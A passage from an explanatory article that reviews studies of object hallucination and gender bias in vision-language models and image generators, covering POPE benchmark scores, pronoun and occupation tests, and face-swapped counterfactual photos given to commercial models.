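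They first checked which absent objects the models mentioned when describing COCO pictures. In pictures with a dining table, the ten objects that most often accompany dining tables accounted for 56% to 66% of the invented objects, depending on the model. Picking at random from the 79 other objects would give about 13%. But objects that accompany tables, such as chairs and cups, are also common in other pictures. Across all pictures, COCO's ten most frequent objects accounted for 42% to 55% of the invented objects, so frequency alone could explain much of the result.

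Their benchmark, POPE, separates the two causes somewhat better. It asks six yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", about each of 500 COCO pictures. Three ask about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. One version picks the absent objects at random, another picks them from the most frequent objects, and the "adversarial" version picks them from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. The table gives the share of absent objects that each model reported as present, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

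| Model (2023) | Random object | Frequent object | Usual companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16% | 31% | 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| LLaVA | 91% | 95% | 98% |

LLaVA answered "yes" to almost everything, which has little to do with co-occurrence. InstructBLIP's results are more informative. In all three versions of the test, it found about 93% of the objects that were present, but its rate of false reports nearly tripled when the test switched from random absent objects to ones that usually appear with the objects in the image. About half of that rise also occurred when the test asked about frequent objects, so the other 14 points are a better estimate of the effect of co-occurrence. Some reports counted as false may be correct, since COCO's annotators are more likely to have missed a real fork on a dining table than on a ski slope.

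This is the reverse of the error in the ski tests, where a classifier missed a present object because its companion was absent.

The scores above describe models from 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. Researchers still use the test, including its adversarial version, as in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026). A newer benchmark tests models on objects across several pictures at once. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.4% and GPT-5 at 63.1%. Leading commercial models of 2025 evidently still invented objects, at least on hard tasks. But these overall scores combine several kinds of difficulty, so they don't show how many of the mistakes involved objects that usually appear together.

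### Gender in newer open models

The most visible error that older captioners made about people has almost disappeared. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six open-weight models on single-person COCO pictures, 1,065 of men and 1,065 of women. It also used VisoGender, a set of pictures of people at work, for which the model has to continue a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". The full phrase also names either an object, such as a stethoscope, or a second person, such as a patient. The table gives the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points, so a negative number means more mistakes about women.

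| Model | COCO captions | Pronoun, object | Pronoun, second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.9 | −2.9 | −8.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.1 | −27.5 | −45.4 |
| Idefics3 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.1 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.0 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

In the 2018 test by Burns and colleagues, the baseline captioner's gap was about −30 points. In both studies, neutral words such as "person" don't count as errors, though the new test uses clearer pictures with one person in each. The pronoun test removes the neutral option, and two models then show large gaps in opposite directions. Both were given the same pictures, so MiniCPM probably favours "his" and Phi "her", whatever the scene. The gap is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on the scene. A model that guessed gender from occupation alone would get male nurses and female doctors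 wrong equally often, so its gap could be zero.

The preference is easy to shift. When Xiang and colleagues gave MiniCPM eight worked examples with women before the object version of the pronoun test, the model's gap changed from −27.5 to 27.2.

For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) used an image generator to make pictures of faceless or hidden figures in 15 occupations, and discarded any with visible signs of gender. When prompted to describe what the person was doing, three of four open models almost always used gender-neutral words. When prompted to label the person "male" or "female", all four labeled every firefighter male, along with 88% to 97% of hairdressers and 72% to 97% of babysitters, although over 90% of US workers in the last two jobs are women. Makeup artists were the only occupation the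 models consistently labeled female.

The hairdressers did not come out female, as they would have if the models had simply guessed from the usual pairing of scene and gender. A default to "male" fits the results better, and it resembles the forced choices that add to amplification in ordinary classifiers. The surroundings still had some influence, since nurses came out mostly female in three of the four models. Clothing also affected the models' internal features. When the researchers measured whether these were closer to male or female words, changing the clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the male signal. One weakness is that the generator may have given its faceless hairdressers a male build that the human checker didn't notice.

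Answers to questions that don't mention gender can also depend on the surroundings. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues asked open models whether the person in a picture could, for example, become a teacher, and measured the gap between men and women in the share of "yes" answers. Slight background blur changed this gap by 166% for LLaVA-OneVision on COCO, but by only 6% for LLaVA-1.5. Because the gaps can be tiny, a large percentage can reflect a small absolute change. For example, a change from 0.006 to 0.016 would be 167%.

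### Tests of commercial models

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of gender is to change the person and keep everything else fixed. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used an image editor to give each person ten faces, one for each combination of five racial categories and two genders. Clothes, pose and background stayed the same. They then showed each model two versions of the same photograph and asked which person earned more, was better educated or seemed safer to approach. They showed each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and dropped the 19.2% of comparisons in which a model refused to answer or changed its answer.

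The models tended to choose the man's face for income and the woman's for safety. They also placed men in higher salary brackets when estimating from a single picture, and GPT-5 had the largest gap. The scene was fixed, so it can't have caused these differences. Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers for the edited pictures with its answers for ordinary photographs, where clothes and settings vary. The salary answers for men and women differed more from the overall pattern in the ordinary photographs, with divergence scores of 11.7 and 7.5, compared with 4.7 and 4.2 for the edited pictures. This suggests that surroundings widen the gap, although the two sets also show different people.

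Researchers have also tested commercial image generators, which draw people rather than recognise them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that neutral prompts such as "a person" produced mostly women in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and mostly men in GPT Image 1.5. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that men appeared in 93.0% of pictures for stereotypically male jobs and 22.5% of those for stereotypically female jobs.

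None of these studies changed only the person's gender in a picture and asked a commercial model which objects it contained, so they don't measure gender-to-object errors in such models. They also didn't test the reverse by changing only the objects and asking a commercial model for the person's gender. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest commercial models in the recognition tests, both have successors. The first experiment could use the edited photographs by Chen and colleagues and ask about the stethoscope or the saucepan instead of the salary.
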